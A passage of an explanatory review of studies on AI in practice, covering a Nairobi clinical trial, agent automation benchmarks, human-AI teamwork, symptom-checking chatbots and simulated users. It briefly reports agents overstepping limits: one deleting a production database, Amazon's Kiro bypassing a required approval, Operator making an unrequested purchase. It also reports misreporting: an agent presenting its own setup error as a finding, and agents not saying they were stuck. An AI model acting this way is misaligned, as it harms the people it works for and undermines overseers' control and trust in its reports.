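All the experiments so far used old scans, written cases or simulated consultations. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice improved the health of real patients. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without an AI system based on GPT-4o.

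The system read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, along with advice the officer could follow or ignore. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of family doctors judged these events without knowing which officers had used the AI.

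| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The adjustment accounts for differences between officers and between clinics. The split between patients with and without AI varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 90 patients with AI and 585 without, while another had 1,088 with and 401 without. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of AI.

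Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the AI reduced treatment failure, though it did not rule out a benefit. The estimate corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate.

The improvement in the officers' records was clearer. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate if the officer had used the AI. But the officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the records may have improved more than the care did.

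The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

These totals imply that in at least 439 cases, an officer failed without justification to follow sound advice fully. That many would remain even if the 716 included all 82 cases with neutral or unsafe advice and all 195 cases of full adherence. The officers may have known things about their patients that were not in the notes. Still, neglect of good advice was far more common in these clinics than bad advice, which may partly explain why the AI made so little measurable difference to patients.

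The trial provides less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

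## Office and software work: what is handed over and what results

The clinical officers in Kenya made every decision themselves, and the AI only commented. In office and software work, a person can hand a whole assignment to an AI agent, a system that operates software and carries out many steps by itself. The agent returns a finished product, which the person accepts or rejects.

### What agents can finish alone

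*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often that product is good enough. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median time a professional had taken on a project was 11.5 hours (average 28.9), and the median cost was $200 (average $633).

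1. The agent receives the client's brief and input files.
2. Three evaluators separately compare its product with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.
3. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's product is at least as good as the professional's.

The index therefore compares AI alone with a human alone and does not test the two working together. It also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or cooperating with colleagues, such as tutoring and project management, so even a rate of 100% would not mean that agents could do every remote job.

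| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The failures in the first round were often basic. About 46% of the agents' products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The second figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may reflect a better set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The third figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

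People are still needed to judge the products. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it, a mismatch that only someone who opened the model would have noticed.

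The reliability of the human evaluators is harder to judge. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every product failed in that round. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of products would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be better evidence of reliability now that agents succeed on a large share of projects.

At a rate of 41.3%, a client has to reject almost six products in ten without knowing beforehand which they will be. Trying the agent first and hiring a freelancer if it fails saves money only if

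cost of the attempt + cost of checking < success rate × freelancer's price.

For the average project, the right-hand side is $261 (0.413 × $633). The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and an attempt that cost that much would leave $111 for checking. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the right-hand side was only $100, so an attempt that used the whole budget would have lost money even without any checking. For a $200 project, the right-hand side is $83 even at the newer rate. These calculations assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects and that the client spots every failure. The index measures savings with autoflation, which counts the cheapest method that worked on each project. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking, so it shows what a client who knew the results in advance could save.

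Agents do less well on the regular work of one research group, Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

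This is consistent with the 41.3%. Epoch's tasks depend on knowing how the organisation does things, such as its chart style, whereas a freelance brief is meant to contain everything the worker needs. Epoch also dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are dropped whenever an AI masters them, the test will keep showing failures on those that remain.

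### Working with AI: three experiments

Most employees share a job with AI rather than hand over all of it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Each participant spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals for quality without knowing who had produced them or how.

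| Arrangement | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI barely changed average quality, perhaps because the AI supplied some of what the colleague would have contributed. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but people with AI produced a more balanced mix whatever their background.

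The evidence that AI improved the work of pairs is weaker, since the difference between pairs with and without it could be due to chance (p = 0.24). People with AI also had an hour's training in using it, so the results combine the effects of the tool and the training. Nobody scored proposals written by GPT-4 alone, so the experiment shows that people did better with AI than without it (augmentation), but it cannot show whether they also did better than AI alone (complementarity).

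In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), AI took the place of a human partner instead of being an extra tool. In October 2024, 2,234 participants spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another participant or an agent based on GPT-4o, and nobody learned which until afterwards. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement.

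People paired with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people paired with each other. Because a human pair contains two workers, it still produced about a third more advertisements in total than one person with an agent (2 ÷ 1.5), at twice the labour. An employer who pays by the hour would prefer the agent, while one who needs as many advertisements as possible from a fixed number of teams would prefer two people.

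On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the text from human-AI pairs 0.32 points higher than the text from human pairs, and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two groups' advertisements did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. No one in the experiment worked alone, so the 50% compares working with an agent to working with another person and does not show how much the agent added to one person's output.

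A trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found instead that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source software projects they knew well. METR allowed AI on a random half of the tasks, and the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Employers who ask their staff how much time AI saves may therefore get inaccurate answers.

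These developers knew their code so well that an assistant without that knowledge could help them little. The tools have also improved. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second trial, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were also consistent with no change. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept tasks out of the trial when they expected AI to help with them, so the true gain was probably larger. Their reluctance also makes the experiment difficult to repeat.

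### Why jobs do not split cleanly

In the first METR trial, the developers spent less time writing code when they could use AI, but they had to spend time writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing the results. Comparing how well a person and an AI do each step of a job leaves out this added time, which matters because each step uses the output of the one before.

Suppose an analyst produces a monthly sales report in three steps. The figures are invented.

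| Step | Time by hand | AI gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the sales figures | 20 minutes | 98% |
| Match inconsistent product names | 5 minutes | 90% |
| Draw the charts | 20 minutes | 98% |

Each time the analyst hands work to the AI, it takes 12 minutes to give instructions and check the result. If there is a mistake, the analyst finds it and redoes everything in that handover. For a run of n steps, the expected time is

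h + (1 − p₁p₂…pₙ)(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ),

where h is the time for one handover, p is the AI's chance of getting a step right and t is the time that step takes by hand.

| Arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Analyst does everything | 45.0 minutes |
| AI collects figures and draws charts | 29.8 minutes |
| AI does all three steps in one run | 18.1 minutes |

The AI is worst at matching names, and handing over that step alone would take 12.5 minutes instead of 5. But if the analyst keeps it, the AI has to stop halfway while the analyst checks the figures, matches the names and gives new instructions for the charts. Letting the AI carry on saves one handover and five minutes of work, and adds about five minutes of redoing on average. This single run stays faster as long as the AI matches the names correctly at least 63% of the time.

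*Chaining Tasks, Redesigning Work* (2026), by the economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues, develops this argument into a general model. Its central result is that assigning each step to whoever does it relatively better can be the wrong policy when an AI can do adjacent steps without a check in between. In data on occupations, they found that steps done by AI tend to occur next to one another, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. The model also explains why a small improvement in AI can cause a sudden change: a firm may hand over a whole run of steps once the AI becomes good enough at the middle step it does worst.

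The single run, however, produces an error in 13.6% of reports before checking, compared with 4.0% when the analyst matches the names (assuming the analyst makes no mistakes). If the check catches half the errors, 6.8% of finished reports will be wrong instead of 2.0%. Checking may also take longer when nobody has seen the intermediate results, and an extra 12 minutes would cancel the time saved.

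When all ten steps of a task must be right, an AI that is 95% reliable at each step gets the whole product right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if its errors are independent. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb model work in which the quality of the product depends on multiplying the quality of its steps. They point out a benefit of partial automation, which is that a person who hands over some steps has more time to do the others well. The remaining human steps then become more valuable, because they limit the quality of the whole product.

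An example from Hong and colleagues shows how an early mistake can spread. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone checking the settings could have corrected the mistake in a minute, but a manager who read only the conclusions might have believed them.

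In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer. If every hour of work carried the same risk of error, the rates would have fallen. The kind of step seems to matter more than how many hours it takes a person. Current models can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it, which a professional can do quickly. Failing at one such step is enough to make a client reject an otherwise good product.

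### How much people hand over

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes between delegating a task to Claude and working on it jointly, for example by refining a draft or asking for feedback. The reports call joint work "augmentation", whether or not the result is better. Of the November 2025 conversations covered in the January 2026 report, 52% were joint work and 45% were delegation. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegated in about three-quarters of cases. These figures predate the large improvement in agents during 2026, so the share of delegated work may now be higher.

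Counting conversations measures delegation only roughly, because someone can delegate one paragraph and spend a week on the rest of the document. Ju and Aral measured delegation within a single task. AI partners did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% for human partners, and people with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits and sent 56% more messages. Much of their work shifted from writing to giving directions. People who delegated more produced better text, but their advertisements were more like everyone else's. Because people chose how much to delegate, delegation may not have caused either difference.

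### Problems when people delegate to agents

Directing an AI agent is a skill that most people are new to. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used agents try Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person did two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers had picked tasks that the agents could do, and participants generally completed them but still ran into five kinds of trouble.

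- **Unclear abilities.** People didn't know what the agent could do or what it needed from them. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was giving the work back.
- **Trust too early.** The agents asked for passwords, or made choices about a trip, before people had any reason to trust them.
- **Different working styles.** Some people wanted to shape every slide and others wanted only the finished set, but the agents usually assumed the second.
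- **Too much to read.** Long activity logs buried the few important steps.
- **Poor self-assessment.** Agents went round in circles on a website they couldn't operate, without reporting that they were stuck.

Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one technical error. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed their own computer or didn't notice that anything was wrong. Corrections could also be slow. One participant felt that removing a block of text from a slide took longer than creating the other seven slides. The sales report example left out this problem, which may force an analyst who finds a small mistake to choose between a slow correction and starting again.

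Both products have changed since, and people will learn with practice, so some of these problems may fade. The study also did not compare using the products with doing the tasks by hand or with an ordinary chatbot. But its tasks were short and harmless, whereas an agent with access to a company's systems can do irreversible damage.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported failures and sorted them into 12 types. It classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part in each contribution, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. All 12 types occurred at both levels, but greater autonomy changed the consequences. When a chatbot oversteps a request, the result may be an altered photograph. When a journalist asked the agent Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. Because the counts include only publicly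 reported failures, they cannot show how often agents fail.

The savings from long runs depend on a person being able to redo the work after finding a mistake, which isn't possible in the most serious cases. An agent in Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so someone checking at the end could only have discovered the loss. Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between approving every step and approving none. For example, an agent could work freely on copies but ask permission before changing or deleting an original.

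A human approval step has to be impossible for the agent to bypass. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the approval and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

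## Members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not know which details to mention. They also may not be able to tell whether the answer is right, whereas a client can usually see when an AI agent has made a bad video.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do when they ask a chatbot about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors drafted ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included some irrelevant details of the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

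1. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.
2. Participants imagined that the scenario was happening to them and looked for help.
3. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant.
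4. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

Each participant did up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also tested the models without participants. They first gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same two questions. Then they replaced the participants with simulated users, copies of GPT-4o instructed to play a patient, consult one of the three models and answer the questions.

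| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | about 43% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

The 48% is calculated from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. People with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming conditions and about the same at choosing what to do. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. In a public summary of the study, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment, but their results support this only for naming conditions.

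The models could supply nearly all the information participants needed to identify the conditions, but they got the course of action wrong almost half the time even with the full scenario. Perfect communication would therefore have raised people's scores on the course of action by only about 13 points. The gap in the first column may also be slightly too large, because a long list is more likely to include a correct condition and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

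### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, making it possible to separate what went wrong before the model answered from what went wrong afterward.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

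The second row is, on average, about 26 percentage points lower than the first. A close reading of 30 conversations suggests why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In a scenario about gallstones, one person told Command R+ about a pain without giving its location, severity or frequency, all of which could have pointed to the cause.

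The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail in the message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Two others began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant gave more details.

The figures fell by at least another 34 points between the second row and the third. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking suggestions at random. Doctors using GPT-4 also did much worse than GPT-4 alone, but they at least had the training to judge its suggestions.

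A single detail in a user's description of symptoms can change a chatbot's advice. Two participants described the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (emergency bleeding around the brain), to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but they note in the caption to the transcripts that only the participant who got the right advice had said the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleeding.

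The pair therefore illustrates incomplete information as well as inconsistency. GPT-4o still gave the first participant bad advice, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is also an emergency and was on the doctors' list for this scenario. The model could have asked how the headache started.

### Why simulated patients did not predict real ones

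Simulated users are cheap, and developers of customer service agents rely on them too. In this experiment, their results were misleadingly good, because they did better than real people on both questions. They also succeeded and failed on different scenarios than real people did.

Bean and colleagues checked whether a simulated score predicted the real score for the same scenario and model. A slope of 1 would mean that the two scores rose together point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Exam questions were no better a guide. Models scored above 80% on questions about some of the conditions, while the people using them scored below 20% in the scenarios.

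One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people left out different things, asked different questions and drew different conclusions from similar answers. The simulated patient was also GPT-4o, which could name a relevant condition for 94.7% of the scenarios by itself. It was instructed to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it may still have recognised which symptoms mattered or which suggestion was right.

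The models received the complete scenario when tested alone, but in conversation they received only what the participant typed. The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% therefore does not measure the effect of dealing with people instead of machines.

The simulated patients are a fairer comparison for real people, since they had the same scenario and consulted the same models through the same kind of chat. With them, the share of relevant conditions fell by 34 points, so the models evidently found it hard to hold a conversation even with another machine. The share was at least 26 points lower still with real people, but they also knew less medicine than GPT-4o, so this difference does not isolate the effect of being human either.

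The missing comparison is between a chatbot and a doctor who talks to the same participants through the same chat window. If people also left out important symptoms with the doctor, and the doctor didn't ask about them, the problem would lie in typed consultations generally. If the doctor asked and got the missing facts, the problem would be how the chatbot questions people.

### Older models, invented symptoms and untrained users

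All three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. That alone would not have helped people much with naming conditions, since the models already scored within about five points of perfect when given all the facts. To help more, a newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from people or at explaining its answer. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

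The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain. A sick person can also answer questions about how something feels, whereas a participant could only look for the answers in the text. But the text listed the symptoms clearly, and a real patient has to notice them first. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

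Real conversations have similar gaps. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 conversations in which people had asked chatbots about health. They found that some users left out context and some asked leading questions that might prompt a model simply to agree. Users sent about 25,000 messages, an average of just over two per conversation, which left few chances to supply a missing fact.

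Participants received no training in how to use a chatbot for medical advice. Several mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be due to stress, which limited the model's replies. Training might have helped, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health have had none, so the lack of training makes the experiment a more realistic test of a public service. Each participant also completed at most two scenarios, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

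### Whether newer chatbots ask before they advise

Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also ask questions when they need to. It adapted 500 cases from medical dialogues and questions, and revealed each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was one of four: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care.

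In the test set, 74 stages gave too little information for any recommendation. On average, the models mainly asked for more information in only 19.0% of these cases. This rose to 33.5% when the researchers told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early. With the same instruction, the models' accuracy on the public half of the test was 73.9% at the final stage, when they had all the information, compared with 58.4% over all stages.

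These figures may leave out some replies that asked questions, because the scoring assigned each reply to a single category and many replies mixed several. For example, when told only that the user felt dizzy, GPT-5.5 gave self-care advice, listed reasons to call an ambulance and put its questions at the end. The test also limited the length of replies, which may have affected 14% of those given without the instruction and could have cut off some questions.

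Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). They gave three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four scripted complaints that began vaguely. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice. In 8 of the 12, it also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency. A patient might follow the advice at the top and never reach the questions, though the experiment did not test this.

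When the models were instructed to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, but the models still did not always ask the right questions. In one script, the patient thought they had food poisoning but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. The researchers also ran this case with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the script disclosed the skipped injection, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. After the disclosure, all the models recognised the danger. Four scripts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the failure resembles the one in Bean and colleagues' experiment because the models had the medical knowledge but lacked the fact they needed to apply it.

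A test that doesn't let a chatbot ask questions cannot measure how well it asks them, and may also give a misleading picture of its advice. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The study's prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 51.6% came from just four scenarios, each in 16 versions. They tested six other models on one version of each scenario. With the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the models replied in their own words to a message worded as a patient might word it, 50% were not urgent enough.

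All the free-text answers that failed recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to an emergency department immediately. Same-day care could still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is much more urgent than advice to stay at home. 60% of the free-text answers also made more urgent care depend on something the patient was supposed to check or report. The safety of such an answer depends on what the patient does next, which a test that stops after one reply cannot measure.

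### Patients with real symptoms

The strongest evidence that questions help comes from a trial with people who were actually ill. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a chatbot to users of the Fitbit health app in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 people completed a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash instructed only to keep to health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four asked the user for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two used standard questions from medical training, and two chose their own questions.

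Of these participants, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Doctors checked 517 of their cases to see whether the reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's five suggestions. The four versions that sought more information were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. The versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases, and the versions that chose their own questions were right in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

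Breda and colleagues also asked other doctors to read the same conversations and list five possible diagnoses. The doctors' lists were less accurate than the AI's. This suggests that AI is not unusually bad at making sense of what ordinary people tell it, although the doctors might have done better if they had asked the questions themselves.

The trial covers only the first of the two losses that Bean and colleagues found, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what patients concluded from it or did next. Its results also depend on the people who saw a health professional and reported the diagnosis, who were fewer than one in ten of those who completed a conversation.

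A system that asks patients questions also did well at a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every conversation in case it became unsafe and never had to stop one.

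The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the questions contributed. It also excluded emergencies and mental health problems, and required patients to use a computer instead of a phone. The doctors who later saw the patients had received AMIE's list, which may have influenced some of the final diagnoses.

Neither study measured whether patients understood their condition better or made better decisions. A much larger trial in China (NCT07250516) did ask people for their own conclusions. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short scenarios, gave an answer without help, and then revised it using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same scenarios, so the trial covers people alone,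 AI alone and the two together. It finished in July 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published the results.

The trial excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If people who rush give worse answers, the stricter limit would favour DeepSeek. The illnesses were also invented, as in the British experiment.

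A trial that began recruiting in Lahore, Pakistan, in July 2026 is designed to address both losses. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a plan to give 220 people either standard GPT-4o or a version that first asks questions, then lists the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what to do. Because the new version changes both the questions and the presentation of the answer, the trial will not show which change caused any improvement. GPT-4o was also already two years old when recruitment began.

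## Service agents and interviewers with simulated and real people

Developers of customer-service agents often test them on simulated users, much like the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' experiment. A widely used test of this kind, *τ-bench* (2024), has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

1. A language model plays the customer and receives a goal. For example, it might have to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat for other models, or only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard.
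2. The agent receives a rule book and tools for looking up and changing records in the company's database.
3. The two exchange messages until the conversation ends.
4. A program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The agent passes only if both are right.

A later version, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, as in technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

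### Real customers in place of simulated ones

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent (GPT-4o) and the scoring the same but had real people play the customer. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They recruited participants in the United States, India and Kenya mainly through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and in Nigeria through referrals. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, who did four tasks each.

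| Customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% |
| United States, all participants | 45.2% |
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6% |
| United States, AAVE | 39.4% |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% |

On average, the agent did as well with speakers of Standard American English as with simulated customers, so the gap between simulated customers and real American ones comes entirely from the AAVE speakers. The difference between the dialect groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details more often for AAVE speakers (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%). Because one group was all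 White and the other all Black, the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point difference is larger than the difference between simulated customers and real American customers.

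Simulated customers also gave a misleading picture of which tasks were hard. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers. Some of that success probably reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, because an agent can fail five times in a row partly through bad luck. The agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers.

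Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused the failure.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent omitted required information or got it wrong in 31.4% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% in the groups of real people. It took unnecessary actions more often with real people (7.6% to 13.3%, compared with 5.6% with simulated customers).

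The failures attributed to human participants are harder to interpret, because the participants were carrying out someone else's request. A participant who forgot to ask for the second exchange caused a failure, but a customer in a real shop might decide not to ask for it, which would not be a mistake. Customers may therefore cause a smaller share of the failures in a real shop.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. In the study, 451 Americans and 31 models played the customer on all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the easiest.

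The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real people. They gave more information at the start, were more polite and were less likely to complain. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, GPT-4o arranged the return of an air purifier in three turns, while a person who gave details only when asked took eight.

Neither the automatic score nor the participants' judgment is reliable alone. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that the program marked as successes. The program can reject a solution that the customer would accept, and a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record.

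### More difficult simulated customers

One response is to make simulated customers less helpful. Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), in *CRAB-Bench*, did this in a test with 200 trip-booking tasks. The agent has to book two flights, a hotel and an attraction that fit together, from a database with about 2,000 unsuitable options. The more human-like customers are terse, neutral or impatient, and follow four further instructions based on the differences that Zhou and colleagues found:

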